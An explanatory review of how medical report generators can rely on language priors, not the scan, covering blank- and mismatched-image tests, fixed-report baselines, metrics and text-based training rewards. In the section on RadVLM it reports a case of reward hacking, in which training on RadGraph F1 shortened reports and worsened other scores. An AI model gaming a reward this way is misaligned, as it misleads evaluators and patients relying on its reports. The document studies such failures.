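# Language-prior dependence in medical vision-language report generators

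## How report generators work and what it means for one to rely on the image

A medical report generator is a model that takes a scan, sometimes with accompanying text, and writes the radiology report. Some generators write fluently even when the image is blank. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chest X-ray system CURE produced the sentence "There is a new left lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia" from an entirely black image. An opacity is a pale patch where the lung should look dark. The word "new" also implies a comparison with an earlier scan, which CURE had not received.

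Radiologists write reports to answer a question from the clinician who ordered the scan. A typical report gives the reason for the referral, the technique, the findings (what the images show) and the impression (what the findings amount to, usually a diagnosis or a ranked list of candidates). Generators write the findings and often the impression. They appeal mostly because they could reduce radiologists' workload. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure that 97% of UK imaging departments cannot keep up with demand.

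CURE's sentence about the black picture came from a language prior, which is a model's prediction of what a report will say before it takes the image into account. A model learns part of this prior from its training reports, and text in the prompt, such as the patient's previous report, can add to it. A prior is not a defect in itself, but it becomes a problem when it determines what the report says about something only the scan can show. *Looking at Radiology Report Generation through a Causal Lens* (Kumar, Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2026) treats the image and the clinical context as separate causes of a radiologist's conclusions, and a radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever may well read the same shadow differently.

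### From scan to text

Most generators pair an image encoder with a language decoder, and recent ones put a connector between them. The encoder divides the scan into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector, which some papers call a projector, converts these lists into image tokens, which are in the format the decoder uses for words. The decoder, now usually a large language model first trained on general text, takes the image tokens and any accompanying text and produces the report one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *BrainDiff* (Patel and Liu, 2026), for example, passes two MRI studies of a patient's brain to a 14-billion-parameter decoder as 438 image tokens on average.

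Write I for the image, C for any accompanying text, and y₁, …, y_T for the T tokens of the report Y. The decoder gives the whole report a probability that is a product of one factor per token:

p(Y | I, C) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I, C)

*Automated Radiology Report Generation Based on Topic-Keyword Semantic Guidance* (2025) sets out the version without C, along with the usual training loss, the cross-entropy. With C put back in, the loss for one report is:

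L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ* | y₁*, …, yₜ₋₁*, I, C)

The asterisks mark words from the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for this scan. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word the radiologist used next.

During training, the model predicts each word from the reference text so far, never from its own earlier output. This is called teacher forcing, which *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (2020) describes as learning to imitate the reference word by word. After training, there is no reference text, so the model predicts each word from what it has already written.

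Neither formula requires any factor to vary with I. If every factor is the same for every image, the product is still a valid probability, the decoder still generates text, and the loss can still be low.

### How the loss falls without the image

How far a generator can lower its training loss without using the image depends on how much of a report the text alone predicts. Chest X-rays resemble one another, and an abnormality may occupy a small part of the image, so, as Sloan and colleagues point out, reports share many similar sentences about normal anatomy. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes methods that use this regularity directly, extracting templates from the training reports and then filling in the details. For brain MRI, Patel and Liu found that 45.1% of the tokens in their single-study reports are boilerplate about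 normal findings, so a loss that weights all tokens equally rewards reciting the template. That figure comes from one collection of brain reports and may not apply to chest X-rays.

Without the image, the lowest total loss any model can reach on average is the conditional entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the report Y that remains once the accompanying text C is known. With the image I, it is H(Y | I, C). The difference between the two is the most the image can lower this minimum loss.

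A hypothetical example shows how little the scan can contribute to reducing a model's loss. In a 60-token report, six tokens depend on the scan, and the preceding text determines the rest. Each of the six is a choice between "present" and "absent" for a finding that 20% of patients have. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has a loss of ln 30,000, or about 10.3 per token. A model that never receives an image, and gives "absent" a probability of 80% each time, can reduce the loss to 0.05. A model that reads scans perfectly can reduce it to 0. The text therefore accounts for more than 99% of the reduction. Real reports are less predictable because radiologists vary their phrasing, but the scan does not determine phrasing either.

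In principle, enough training should push the model to use the scan to gain that 0.05, but the pressure is weak and indirect. *Analyzing and Enhancing Visual Learning in LLM-based Radiology Report Generation* (2026) derives how the image encoder in such systems gets its supervision only through the stacked layers of the decoder.

Teacher forcing further weakens the pressure on the model to use the image. A reference report in Yang and colleagues' paper mentions an enlarged heart, then fluid around both lungs, then fluid in the lungs themselves. These findings often occur together in heart failure. When the model predicts the last one, the radiologist's preceding words have already made it likely, so the model can lower its loss by learning that the findings occur together. Kumar and colleagues describe a generator that has learned this kind of association and mentions disease B whenever disease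 A is present, even when the image shows no B.

Cheng and Subramanian (2026), in *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation*, found in a controlled experiment that a model relies less on the image as the preceding text grows. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the gap in performance between real and blank images narrows as the experimenters supply more of the report. An ideal model would also show some narrowing, because a radiologist who looked at the scan wrote the supplied text, which therefore contains real information about the scan. The danger is that in actual use the model generates the preceding text itself, so an unsupported first sentence becomes evidence for the next.

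*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026), a study of three-dimensional CT, uses "template collapse" to describe generators that repeat long, normal-sounding reports across patients. Two language models trained for the study to write reports directly from image features produced 1.51 and 1.97 positive findings per report, compared with 3.43 per scan in the reference data. A strong language prior could explain the shortfall, but so could an encoder that misses faint abnormalities, and a count of findings cannot distinguish between the two.

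### The data and the scores

Three collections of chest X-rays appear often in this literature. IU X-Ray, from Indiana University, has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports, with one examination per patient. MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images and 227,835 reports from 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital, many of whom were examined more than once. PadChest-GR is bilingual, and its annotators linked individual findings in the reports to boxes on the images.

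Researchers score a generator by comparing its report with the reference report, and they use three main families of score:

- BLEU counts shared wording. BLEU-4 takes the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in the generated text that also occur in the reference, combines them as a geometric mean, and penalises output that is too short.
- CheXbert F1 counts shared diagnoses. CheXbert is a text classifier that extracts 14 labels from a chest X-ray report: 12 observations, such as pleural effusion, plus "support devices" and "no finding". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the generated labels are right) and recall (how many of the reference labels turn up). CheXpert is an older, rule-based labeller with the same 14 labels, and some papers report agreement under that name.
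- RadGraph F1 counts shared clinical statements. A parser turns each report into a graph of entities ("effusion", "left") and the relations between them, and the score measures the overlap between the two graphs.

Papers can calculate these scores in slightly different ways, so two papers can both report "CheXbert F1" and mean different quantities. Yang and colleagues, for example, treat an uncertain label as positive in the F1 that pools all reports, but leave uncertain labels out of the F1 that they average report by report. None of the scores uses the scan in its calculation.

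### Changing the image

To find out whether the scan affects the report, an experimenter has to change the scan and hold everything else fixed. Image dependence is how much the generated text, or its score, changes as a result. There are five common ways to change the scan.

| Condition | What the generator receives | What remains of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Text only, with no image tokens in the prompt | Nothing |
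| Blank image | A uniform black or grey picture, or zeroed image tokens | Nothing, though the input still has a place for an image |
| Patch-shuffled image | The correct scan, cut into squares and put back in random order | Local texture and brightness, without the anatomical layout |
| Mismatched image | A real scan from another patient or study | What scans have in common, and nothing specific to this patient |
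| Region occlusion | The correct scan with the evidence for one finding covered or erased | Everything except that evidence |

Papers use "shuffled" both for images with their patches rearranged and for mismatched images. Two papers on medical question answering, where a model gives short answers about an image instead of writing a report, use the word differently. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) puts the 32×32 patches of the correct image in random order, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) substitutes a randomly chosen image from the same benchmark. Both subtract accuracy on shuffled images from accuracy on real ones and call the result the Visual Reliance Score. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which method was used, because the two papers report nearly the same values for the same three models: 0.128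 in one and 0.127 in the other for the base model, and 0.105 and 0.100 in both for two versions with further training.

Blank images have a different drawback, because generators are usually not trained on anything like them. A drop in score therefore combines the effect of losing visual information with the effect of an unfamiliar input. This is why Patel and Liu substitute another patient's scans, which are the kind of input the model was trained on. Some systems are also not designed to return an empty report. In the setup that Yang and colleagues tested, CURE describes the same 29 anatomical regions whatever image it receives.

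The mismatched image gives the most useful single number, the image effect:

image effect = score with the correct image − score with a mismatched image

Both scores use the same prompt, reference report and metric, so subtracting one from the other removes the part of the score that comes from writing typical report text. It also removes the score floor, which is the score one patient's reference report gets against another patient's simply because reports resemble each other.

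A generator can show a small image effect even when it uses the scans. If both patients are healthy, the same report may be right for both, so a generator that uses every scan fully would show no effect on that pair. The effect also measures changes in scores, which can differ from changes in the text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, further training on image-question pairs raised the model's Visual Reliance Score from 0.09 to 0.17 on 100 questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, while the share of answers that changed when the picture changed fell from 43% to 29%. This is possible because the score depends only on the difference between how many answers go from right to wrong and how many go from wrong to right. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect it. Neither figure is precise with only 100 questions, but the example shows why it is useful to measure changes in the output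 as well as the score.

### Correct, dependent, grounded

A report is correct if what it states is true of the patient. It depends on the image if a different image would have produced a different report. Its statements are visually grounded if the generator makes each one because of the evidence for it in the image. Papers often present one of these properties as proof of another.

Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and already has a drain in place to treat it. A generator that copies "pneumothorax" from the previous report in its prompt is correct, but it would write the same word if the image were blank. A second generator writes "pneumothorax" because it detects the drain, a bright tube that is easy to see. Its report depends on the image, since it would not mention a pneumothorax if given a scan from a patient without a drain. But it would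 still report one if the faint edge of the collapsed lung, the actual evidence, were covered, so its statement is correct and image-dependent without being grounded. If the lung has re-expanded by the next scan and the drain is still there, this generator will wrongly report a pneumothorax.

It is even harder to tell whether a generator used the image when the patient has no abnormality. A fixed template would also produce a sentence like "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax is present", so matching a reference report that includes it is almost no evidence that the generator used the image.

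Correctly placed boxes on the image do not establish grounding either. Yang and colleagues asked four systems to locate and describe named anatomical regions, using 2,381 sets of regions from 500 test images, and then repeated the task with a black image. They counted a set as a success when every box in it overlapped sufficiently with its true region. CURE succeeded on 71.1% of the sets with the real images and 29.1% with the black one. ChEX, another chest X-ray system, succeeded on 19.7% and 18.0%. Hearts and lungs sit in much the same place on every chest X-ray, so a model can learn where the boxes usually go without finding anything in the scan it is given.

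## 2019 to 2021: Methods that never saw the image matched trained generators

Researchers first measured the problem by comparing trained generators with baselines that produce reports without the scan. A baseline might return one fixed report for every patient, or pick a report at random from the training data. A generator that gets useful information from the scan should outscore every such baseline, but several generators did not on the scores then in common use.

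### Random reports and language models

In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) compared their generator with two methods that did not use the image. Noise-RNN was a language model that generated free text. "Major Class" produced no text and answered "negative" for every label. They measured CheXpert accuracy, the proportion of the 14 CheXpert labels on which the generated and reference reports agree.

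On IU X-Ray, which the paper calls Open-I, Noise-RNN reached 0.914 and Major Class 0.911. The full generator, which had the images and some reinforcement learning on the labels, reached 0.918. TieNet (0.902) and Show, Attend and Tell (0.908), two existing image-based systems, scored below both image-free methods. The generator's lead was wider on MIMIC-CXR, where its best version reached 0.868, compared with 0.803 for Noise-RNN and 0.828 for Major Class. More of the labels are positive there (16.7%, compared with 5.4% on IU X-Ray), so answering "negative" every time is wrong more often.

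Boag, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, tested random retrieval, retrieval of the report for the most similar training image, and n-gram language models, which choose each word from the few words before it. The n-gram text was more clinically accurate than random but grammatical sentences, but the random sentences scored higher on BLEU and on CIDEr, another wording score, which gives less weight to phrases found in most reports. The more sophisticated models still did best on both wording and clinical correctness, so the results raised more doubt about the scores than about the generators.

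Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, built a constant report from common sentences describing normal findings and used it for every patient in IU X-Ray. In one example, the patient has an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, but the constant report describes the heart as normal and the lungs as clear. Two of its three sentences are wrong, yet it scores 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

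The constant report had a CheXpert accuracy of 0.915, compared with 0.918 for an encoder-decoder with attention that the same team trained. They also calculated the AUC, which for yes-or-no labels is the average of sensitivity (the share of positive cases the method finds) and specificity (the share of negative cases it leaves negative). A constant report always gets 0.5 because it gives every case the same labels, so for each label one of these measures is 1 and the other is 0. The trained model got 0.508. Copying the report of the most similar training image gave the highest AUC in the comparison, 0.518, but a lower accuracy than the constant report, 0.903. All of these AUCs are close to chance, even though every accuracy is above 0.9.

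### One report for every patient

Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori made the most thorough comparison of this period in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation* (2021). They trained three systems on IU X-Ray. Show, Attend and Tell, an image-captioning method from 2015, focuses on different regions of the image as it generates each word. MRA generates the impression from the whole image and then the findings sentence by sentence. CDGPT2 predicts disease tags from the image and passes the tags and image features to GPT-2, a pre-trained language model. The team kept 2,775 records that had two views and a complete report, set 250 aside at random for testing, and repeated the split five times.

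Their first baseline is a single report from the training set. Given a set R of training reports and a metric s, it picks

c = argmax_{r ∈ R} s(r, R)

The method tries each training report as the answer for every training patient and keeps the one with the best score. Babar and colleagues did this separately for BLEU-4, CIDEr-D (a version of CIDEr that penalises differences in length) and CheXpert accuracy. Comparing every report with every other would be slow, so they tabulated in advance how often each run of words and each label occurs.

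Their second baseline assembles a report from common words, in two steps:

1. Choose as many words as the average training report contains. At each turn, add the word for which the largest number of training reports contain more copies than the new report has so far. Suppose 80% of reports contain "no" at least twice and 70% contain "heart" at least once. The second "no" then goes in before the first "heart".
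2. Put the words in order. Take the most frequent word pair in the training reports, find a fragment that ends with its first word and another that begins with its second, and join them. Continue down the list of pairs until only one fragment is left.

The first step aims for a high BLEU-1 score, which ignores word order, and the second for a high BLEU-2 score, which counts pairs of adjacent words. The resulting text is ungrammatical and meaningless, but it had the highest BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 scores in the comparison, 0.508 and 0.337. The best of the three trained systems reached 0.364 and 0.231.

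### Exchanging the reports between patients

The baselines show how high a method can score without an image, but not whether the three generators used the images they were given. To test this, Babar and colleagues shuffled each generator's test-set reports and scored them again, so that nearly every report was compared with another patient's reference.

This permutation test is equivalent to giving the generator a mismatched image, with patient j's scan in place of patient i's. Both procedures compare f(xⱼ), the report generated from patient j's scan, with rᵢ, patient i's reference. The drop in score is therefore the image effect, and measuring it takes no further runs of the generator.

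The equivalence holds only if the scan is the generator's only input. If the prompt also contains patient i's previous report, permutation swaps that report too, so the experimenter has to rerun the generator with only the scan changed.

The table gives average scores on IU X-Ray for findings and impression together.

| Method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE | CIDEr-D | CheXpert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
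| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.105 | 0.298 | 0.330 | 0.870 |
| Show, Attend and Tell, permuted | 0.088 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.874 |
| MRA, permuted | 0.092 | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.311 | 0.324 | 0.863 |
| CDGPT2, permuted | 0.092 | 0.288 | 0.221 | 0.854 |
| Fixed report chosen for BLEU-4 | 0.130 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.910 |
| Fixed report chosen for CIDEr-D | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.321 | 0.868 |
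| Fixed report chosen for accuracy | 0.067 | 0.231 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| Report assembled from common words | 0.115 | 0.276 | 0.260 | 0.743 |

After permutation, accuracy fell by 0.008 for Show, Attend and Tell and by 0.009 for CDGPT2, and rose by 0.001 for MRA. A generator that got every label right would have lost at least about 0.09. It would score 1.0 before permutation, and afterward it could do no better on average than the best fixed report, which reached about 0.91.

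Babar and colleagues tested the differences by resampling the test set 1,000 times, and only CDGPT2's drop in ROUGE was statistically significant. They concluded that the three systems tend to learn models that don't depend on the image. The scores are more consistent with a weak dependence than with none. All nine permuted scores for BLEU-4, ROUGE and CIDEr-D were lower than the originals, and CDGPT2's CIDEr-D fell by about a third. A test set of 250 reports can easily miss a small effect, especially when about 70% of them are normal. In roughly half of the random pairings, both patients were normal, so exchanging their reports would change little.

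### When a generator loses to a fixed report

All three generators were less accurate than the best fixed report, which ignores the image. A generator can use the scan and still be less accurate than a fixed report, so this result doesn't show that the generators ignored the scan.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have a pleural effusion. A fixed report that says "no effusion" is right for 950 patients, an accuracy of 0.950. A generator that finds 30 of the 50 effusions but wrongly reports one in 40 other patients is right for 940, an accuracy of 0.940. The generator scores lower even though the fixed report finds no effusions. Permuting the generator's reports among the patients assigns its 70 mentions of effusion at random and lowers its accuracy to about 0.887.

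More generally, let p be the share of patients who have a finding, q the share for whom the generator reports it, and a the share for whom both are true. Then:

accuracy = 1 − p − q + 2a

Permutation breaks any link between report and patient, so a becomes pq on average, and accuracy falls by 2(a − pq). The drop is zero when the generator reports the finding as often in patients without it as in patients with it. The comparison with a fixed report instead shows whether correct positive findings outnumber false alarms. When findings are rare, a method that reports no findings is hard to beat.

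The permutation results are therefore the better evidence about image dependence, while the fixed reports are more useful for judging the scores. They show that an accuracy of 0.91 on this dataset does not indicate whether a system can find disease.

### Why a normal report fits most patients

Babar and colleagues trace the problem to how radiologists write. A chest X-ray report usually covers four topics: the heart's size and outline, the condition of the lungs, lung problems related to the heart, and fractures. Reports rarely omit a topic, and they rarely describe an abnormality under all four. A well-chosen normal report therefore shares much of its wording even with a sick patient's report.

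The fixed report chosen for BLEU-4 was more accurate than Show, Attend and Tell on both normal studies (0.924 versus 0.893) and abnormal ones (0.905 versus 0.855). An abnormal study typically has a positive result for only a few of the 14 labels, so a report that misses every abnormality can still agree with the reference on most labels.

The trained generators had learned to do much the same as the methods that never saw the image. Babar and colleagues found that about 28 distinct words, 35 distinct word pairs or four distinct sentences were enough to generate reports for the whole corpus. MRA's reports were the longest, averaging 47 words, compared with 32 for the other two generators, and also the most similar to one another.

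The trained systems did better against the image-free baselines on ROUGE and CIDEr-D. Show, Attend and Tell and CDGPT2 both had significantly higher ROUGE scores than all of the baselines, but their CIDEr-D scores did not differ significantly from those of most baselines. Babar and colleagues expected the baselines to do poorly on CIDEr-D because it gives little weight to phrases that occur in every report, and a fixed report consists largely of such phrases.

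Published CIDEr scores look much more favourable to trained generators, but they are on a different scale. Liu and colleagues reported 1.276 for Show, Attend and Tell on IU X-Ray, while Babar and colleagues got 0.396 for the same method on findings alone and could not explain the discrepancy. Even Liu and colleagues' image-free Noise-RNN scored 0.747, higher than anything in the table above. Comparisons within one paper are safer, and Liu and colleagues' full generator clearly outscored Noise-RNN, by 1.424 to 0.747.

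### The weaker case on MIMIC-CXR

Babar and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the three systems on MIMIC-CXR, so they calculated their baselines on its findings sections and compared them with Liu and colleagues' published scores. The best fixed report had an accuracy of 0.871, compared with 0.868 for the generator that Liu and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on clinical accuracy.

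This comparison is weak evidence. The two teams used different versions of the data and different test sets, and Liu and colleagues' own image-free method, Major Class, scored only 0.828. In their data even the most common label, support devices, is positive in only 22,227 of 69,031 cases, so no fixed report should score higher than one that marks every label negative, if the data and the counting are the same. The gap between the fixed report's 0.871 and Major Class's 0.828 therefore probably comes from differences between the two set-ups, and it is more than ten times the gap between the fixed report and the trained generator. Within Liu and colleagues' paper, the trained generator beats Major Class by 0.040.

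Reinforcement learning raised accuracy partly by making the generator less likely to report a finding. The generator's recall, pooled over all labels, was 0.227, compared with 0.400 for copying the report of the most similar training image.

Lovelace and Mortazavi (2020), in *Learning to Generate Clinically Coherent Chest X-Ray Reports*, avoided this problem by calculating F1 on positive labels only, so a report that mentions no findings gets no credit. On MIMIC-CXR, Show, Attend and Tell had a pooled F1 of 0.282, while copying the report from the most similar image scored 0.335. The image features evidently contained clinical information that Show, Attend and Tell left out of its reports. Lovelace and Mortazavi also trained a transformer and then fine-tuned it on clinical labels, which reached 0.411.

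A fixed report can also earn credit under F1. Suppose a report attributes the same five common findings to every patient, namely support devices, airspace opacity, an enlarged heart, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and pleural effusion. Calculated from Liu and colleagues' label counts, its pooled F1 would be about 0.39. If F1 is instead calculated for each label and then averaged, the score falls to about 0.15, compared with 0.228 for the fine-tuned transformer. These comparisons are rough because the two papers used different releases of MIMIC-CXR.

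### Better encoders and newer systems

If the early generators made little use of the image partly because their encoders supplied little clinical information, a better encoder should help. Nazarov, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) tested this in *On the Importance of Image Encoding in Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* by combining four image encoders with three decoders on MIMIC-CXR. The standard encoder learned only through the decoder's loss. For the "fine-grained" encoder, they trained two image classifiers, one on 14 disease labels and one on 410 more specific labels such as "mild pneumonia", then froze them while training the decoder.

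With every decoder, the fine-grained encoder raised the F1 averaged over labels, from 0.169 to 0.220 with a plain transformer, from 0.211 to 0.236 with a more elaborate one, and from 0.153 to 0.172 with a recurrent network. BLEU-4 hardly changed, falling slightly with the recurrent decoder. Two encoders based on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, gave lower F1 scores than the standard encoder. Nazarov and colleagues suspect that these encoders had learned the common wording of the impression sections used to train them.

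Changing only the encoder changed the clinical score, which suggests that these generators used the image to some extent. The experiment does not measure how much, because it included no mismatched images. The fine-grained encoder differed from the standard one in architecture as well as training.

In a further experiment, Nazarov and colleagues replaced the image with the correct fine-grained labels, written out as text, and F1 rose to 0.778. A decoder can evidently write a clinically accurate report once it has the findings. The score somewhat overstates the decoder's accuracy, since the labels came from the same reference reports that the team used for scoring.

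Current chest X-ray systems such as MAIRA-2 and CheXagent-2 have replaced these architectures with ones that use large language models as decoders, and some of them beat a fixed report. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match the findings in generated and reference reports and count the clinically significant errors. They also built a template of only normal findings for each dataset and scored it as the report for every patient. On MIMIC-CXR, the template had 2.53 significant errors per report, compared with 2.08 for CheXagent-2 and 2.28 for MAIRA-2. Across ten chest X-ray models and three datasets, 6 of 30 runs were significantly better than the template. CT models did much worse, with 38 of 41 runs significantly worse than the template.

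As with accuracy, a model loses to the template when its false alarms outnumber its correct findings, which can happen even if it uses the scan. Comparing how often a model reports a finding in patients with and without it is more informative. NV-Reason-CT reported atelectasis in 47% of the studies whose reference mentioned it and 11% of those whose reference did not. CT-CHAT, which according to *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* also repeats long normal templates, reported it in 57% and 49%. Another CT model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of all studies and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate.

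## 2019 to 2026: Why rewards computed from text cannot detect a missing image

The usual training loss scores a generator one word at a time and gives no extra weight to the words that matter clinically. Since 2019, many teams have added a second training stage, reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes whole reports and a reward scores each one. Most of these rewards are text-based, meaning a program scores the generated report by comparing it with the radiologist's reference report. The rewards have become more clinical over time, and clinical scores have risen with them, but a text-based reward gives a report the same score whether the generator used the scan or guessed.

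### From shared words to shared findings

Liu and colleagues first used CIDEr as the reward, with a method called self-critical training. The generator samples a report Z at random from its own probabilities. It also writes a report Zᵍ by choosing the most likely word each time. With Z* as the reference report and r as the reward, the loss is:

L = −E[r(Z, Z*) − r(Zᵍ, Z*)]

Training makes the words of the sampled report more likely if it outscores the default report and less likely if it scores lower. The method does not need the derivative of the reward r, so any program that scores text can supply it.

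Liu and colleagues also pointed out how a generator could exploit such a reward. If the reference reads "no pleural effusion", the phrase "mild pleural effusion" scores higher than an unrelated sentence or an empty report, although it has the diagnosis backwards. They therefore added a reward based on CheXpert labels. For each label t it is:

rₜ = Σₛ p(s | lₜ(Z)) · p(s | lₜ(Z*)), with s either "disease" or "no disease"

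Here lₜ is the labeller's output for a report: positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Liu and colleagues set the probability of disease to 1 for a positive label, 0.5 for an uncertain one, and 0 for "negative" or "not mentioned". The reward for a label is therefore 1 when the two reports agree and 0 when only one of them is positive. A generator gets the same reward for omitting a finding as for ruling it out.

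*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) replaced labels with clinical entities, such as diseases and parts of the body. Its simpler reward measured how many entities the two reports share. According to a survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a second version was needed to control the overestimation of disease. It adds a language inference model, which judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. For each entity in a generated sentence, the method finds the most similar sentence in the reference. The entity earns credit in two cases:

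- It also occurs in the reference, and the two sentences do not contradict each other.
- The reference sentence entails the generated one.

"Mild pleural effusion" now receives no credit against "no pleural effusion", provided the inference model classifies the pair as a contradiction. The method repeats the check from the reference to the generated report and takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

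The entity recogniser in that work was not specific to chest X-rays. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, used RadGraph instead and, across two datasets, reported gains of up to 14.2% and 25.3% on measures of factual correctness and completeness. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) rewarded similarity between two reports, measured with CXR-BERT, a language model for radiology text. It also proposed using this similarity to evaluate reports, so a generator could be trained and evaluated on the same measure.

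RadCliQ combines four scores into one: BLEU, RadGraph F1, the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert labels, and BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations. Its designers weighted the four scores to match radiologists' judgements. A lower RadCliQ indicates a better report.

Some recent work has gone back to rewarding shared wording. *REVA-PO* (2026) compares BLEU-4, CheXpert F1 and RadGraph F1 as rewards and adopts BLEU-4. CheXpert F1 varied widely among reports sampled for the same scan, and training on it repeatedly collapsed early. Large swings are easy to produce with this score because, when the reference has one positive label, a report with only that label scores 1 and a report that omits it scores 0. *SDR* (2026) proposes a continuous reward that treats the findings as a set, because their order in a report carries little meaning.

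*DobicVLM* (2026) writes its reward as R(y, y*, x), where x is the model's input, but none of the four components uses x. They score the presence of standard section headings (weight 0.30), the share of listed anatomical terms that appear in the report (0.30), ROUGE-L overlap with the reference impression (0.35) and length (0.05). A single fixed report with the right headings, all the anatomical terms and an acceptable length would earn at least 0.65 for every patient, whatever its overlap with the reference.

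### One training step

Several recent systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that is being trained.) Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to RadVLM, a chest X-ray model, and to Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model on which they built it. One step works as follows:

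1. The current model samples eight reports for the same scan and prompt. Papers call these samples rollouts.
2. The reward compares each report with the reference and returns R₁, …, R₈.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight).
4. The algorithm updates the model so that every token in a report with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a report with a negative advantage less likely.

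Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The update maximises the average over tokens of:

min(ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â) − β · KL

The clip limits how much the model can gain by changing a token's probability in one update. The KL term penalises drift from the starting model. Gundersen and colleagues ran 300 steps with 512 scans each, sampling about 1.2 million reports in total.

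Suppose the reference mentions a pleural effusion, and two of the eight sampled reports mention it too. Those two get a reward of 1.0 and the other six get 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the advantages are about +1.7 and −0.6. Every token in the two higher-scoring reports gets +1.7, including the tokens about the ribs. The advantage is the same whether the model gave "effusion" its probability because of a shadow at the base of the lung or gives the word the same probability for every patient.

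Subtracting the mean reward removes some of the credit for boilerplate. Once all eight reports contain the right headings, the headings no longer affect any report's advantage. The same subtraction can remove the signal about a finding. If a model writes "effusion" only 2% of the time, whatever the scan shows, the chance that at least one of eight reports mentions it is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, no report mentions an effusion, so the reward cannot favour one that does, which slows the training that might correct the model's strong language prior.

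### Which reward suits RadVLM

Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM with four different rewards and tested the results on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. All scores except RadCliQ are percentages.

| Reward used in training | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, averaged over labels | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
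| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph F1 more than halved the length of the reports and worsened every score in the table except RadGraph F1 itself. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Even RadGraph F1 rose only slightly, and training on any of the other three rewards raised it more. This may be partly because the reward used a "complete" version of the score, while the table reports a "partial" one.

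GLEU, a relative of BLEU, compares only wording, but using it as a reward raised the clinical scores almost as much as using RadCliQ did. One possible explanation is that a generator has to get the findings right to reproduce a radiologist's wording. Another is that, with either reward, the model learned the usual phrasing of MIMIC-CXR reports and how often each finding occurs in them. All the scores come from reports generated from the correct scans, so they are consistent with both explanations.

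Scores on GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinically significant errors, also improved, although GREEN was not used in any reward. Gundersen and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains extend beyond the reward. This is good evidence against simple reward hacking, but GREEN also compares the generated report with the reference, so it cannot show where the findings came from.

Gundersen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL with RadCliQ as the reward, without first fine-tuning it on radiology data. Its RadGraph F1 rose from 10.8 to 22.5, higher than RadVLM's score before reinforcement learning. Its pooled CheXbert F1 rose from 35.3 to 47.4, but the F1 averaged over labels rose only from 20.4 to 22.3. Common findings dominate the pooled score, while the average counts all findings equally. A model that had mainly learned report style and the most frequent findings would show this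 pattern, but so might one that could see only the more obvious abnormalities.

### The formal argument

Let π be a generator that assigns probabilities to reports y, given a scan I and accompanying text C. Let y* be the reference report. The average reward is:

J(π) = E over patients of E over y drawn from π(· | I, C) of R(y, y*)

The scan affects this expression only through π. Once the generator has written y, the reward depends only on y and y*. Two generators that write the same report for the same patient therefore get the same reward, even if one received a blank image.

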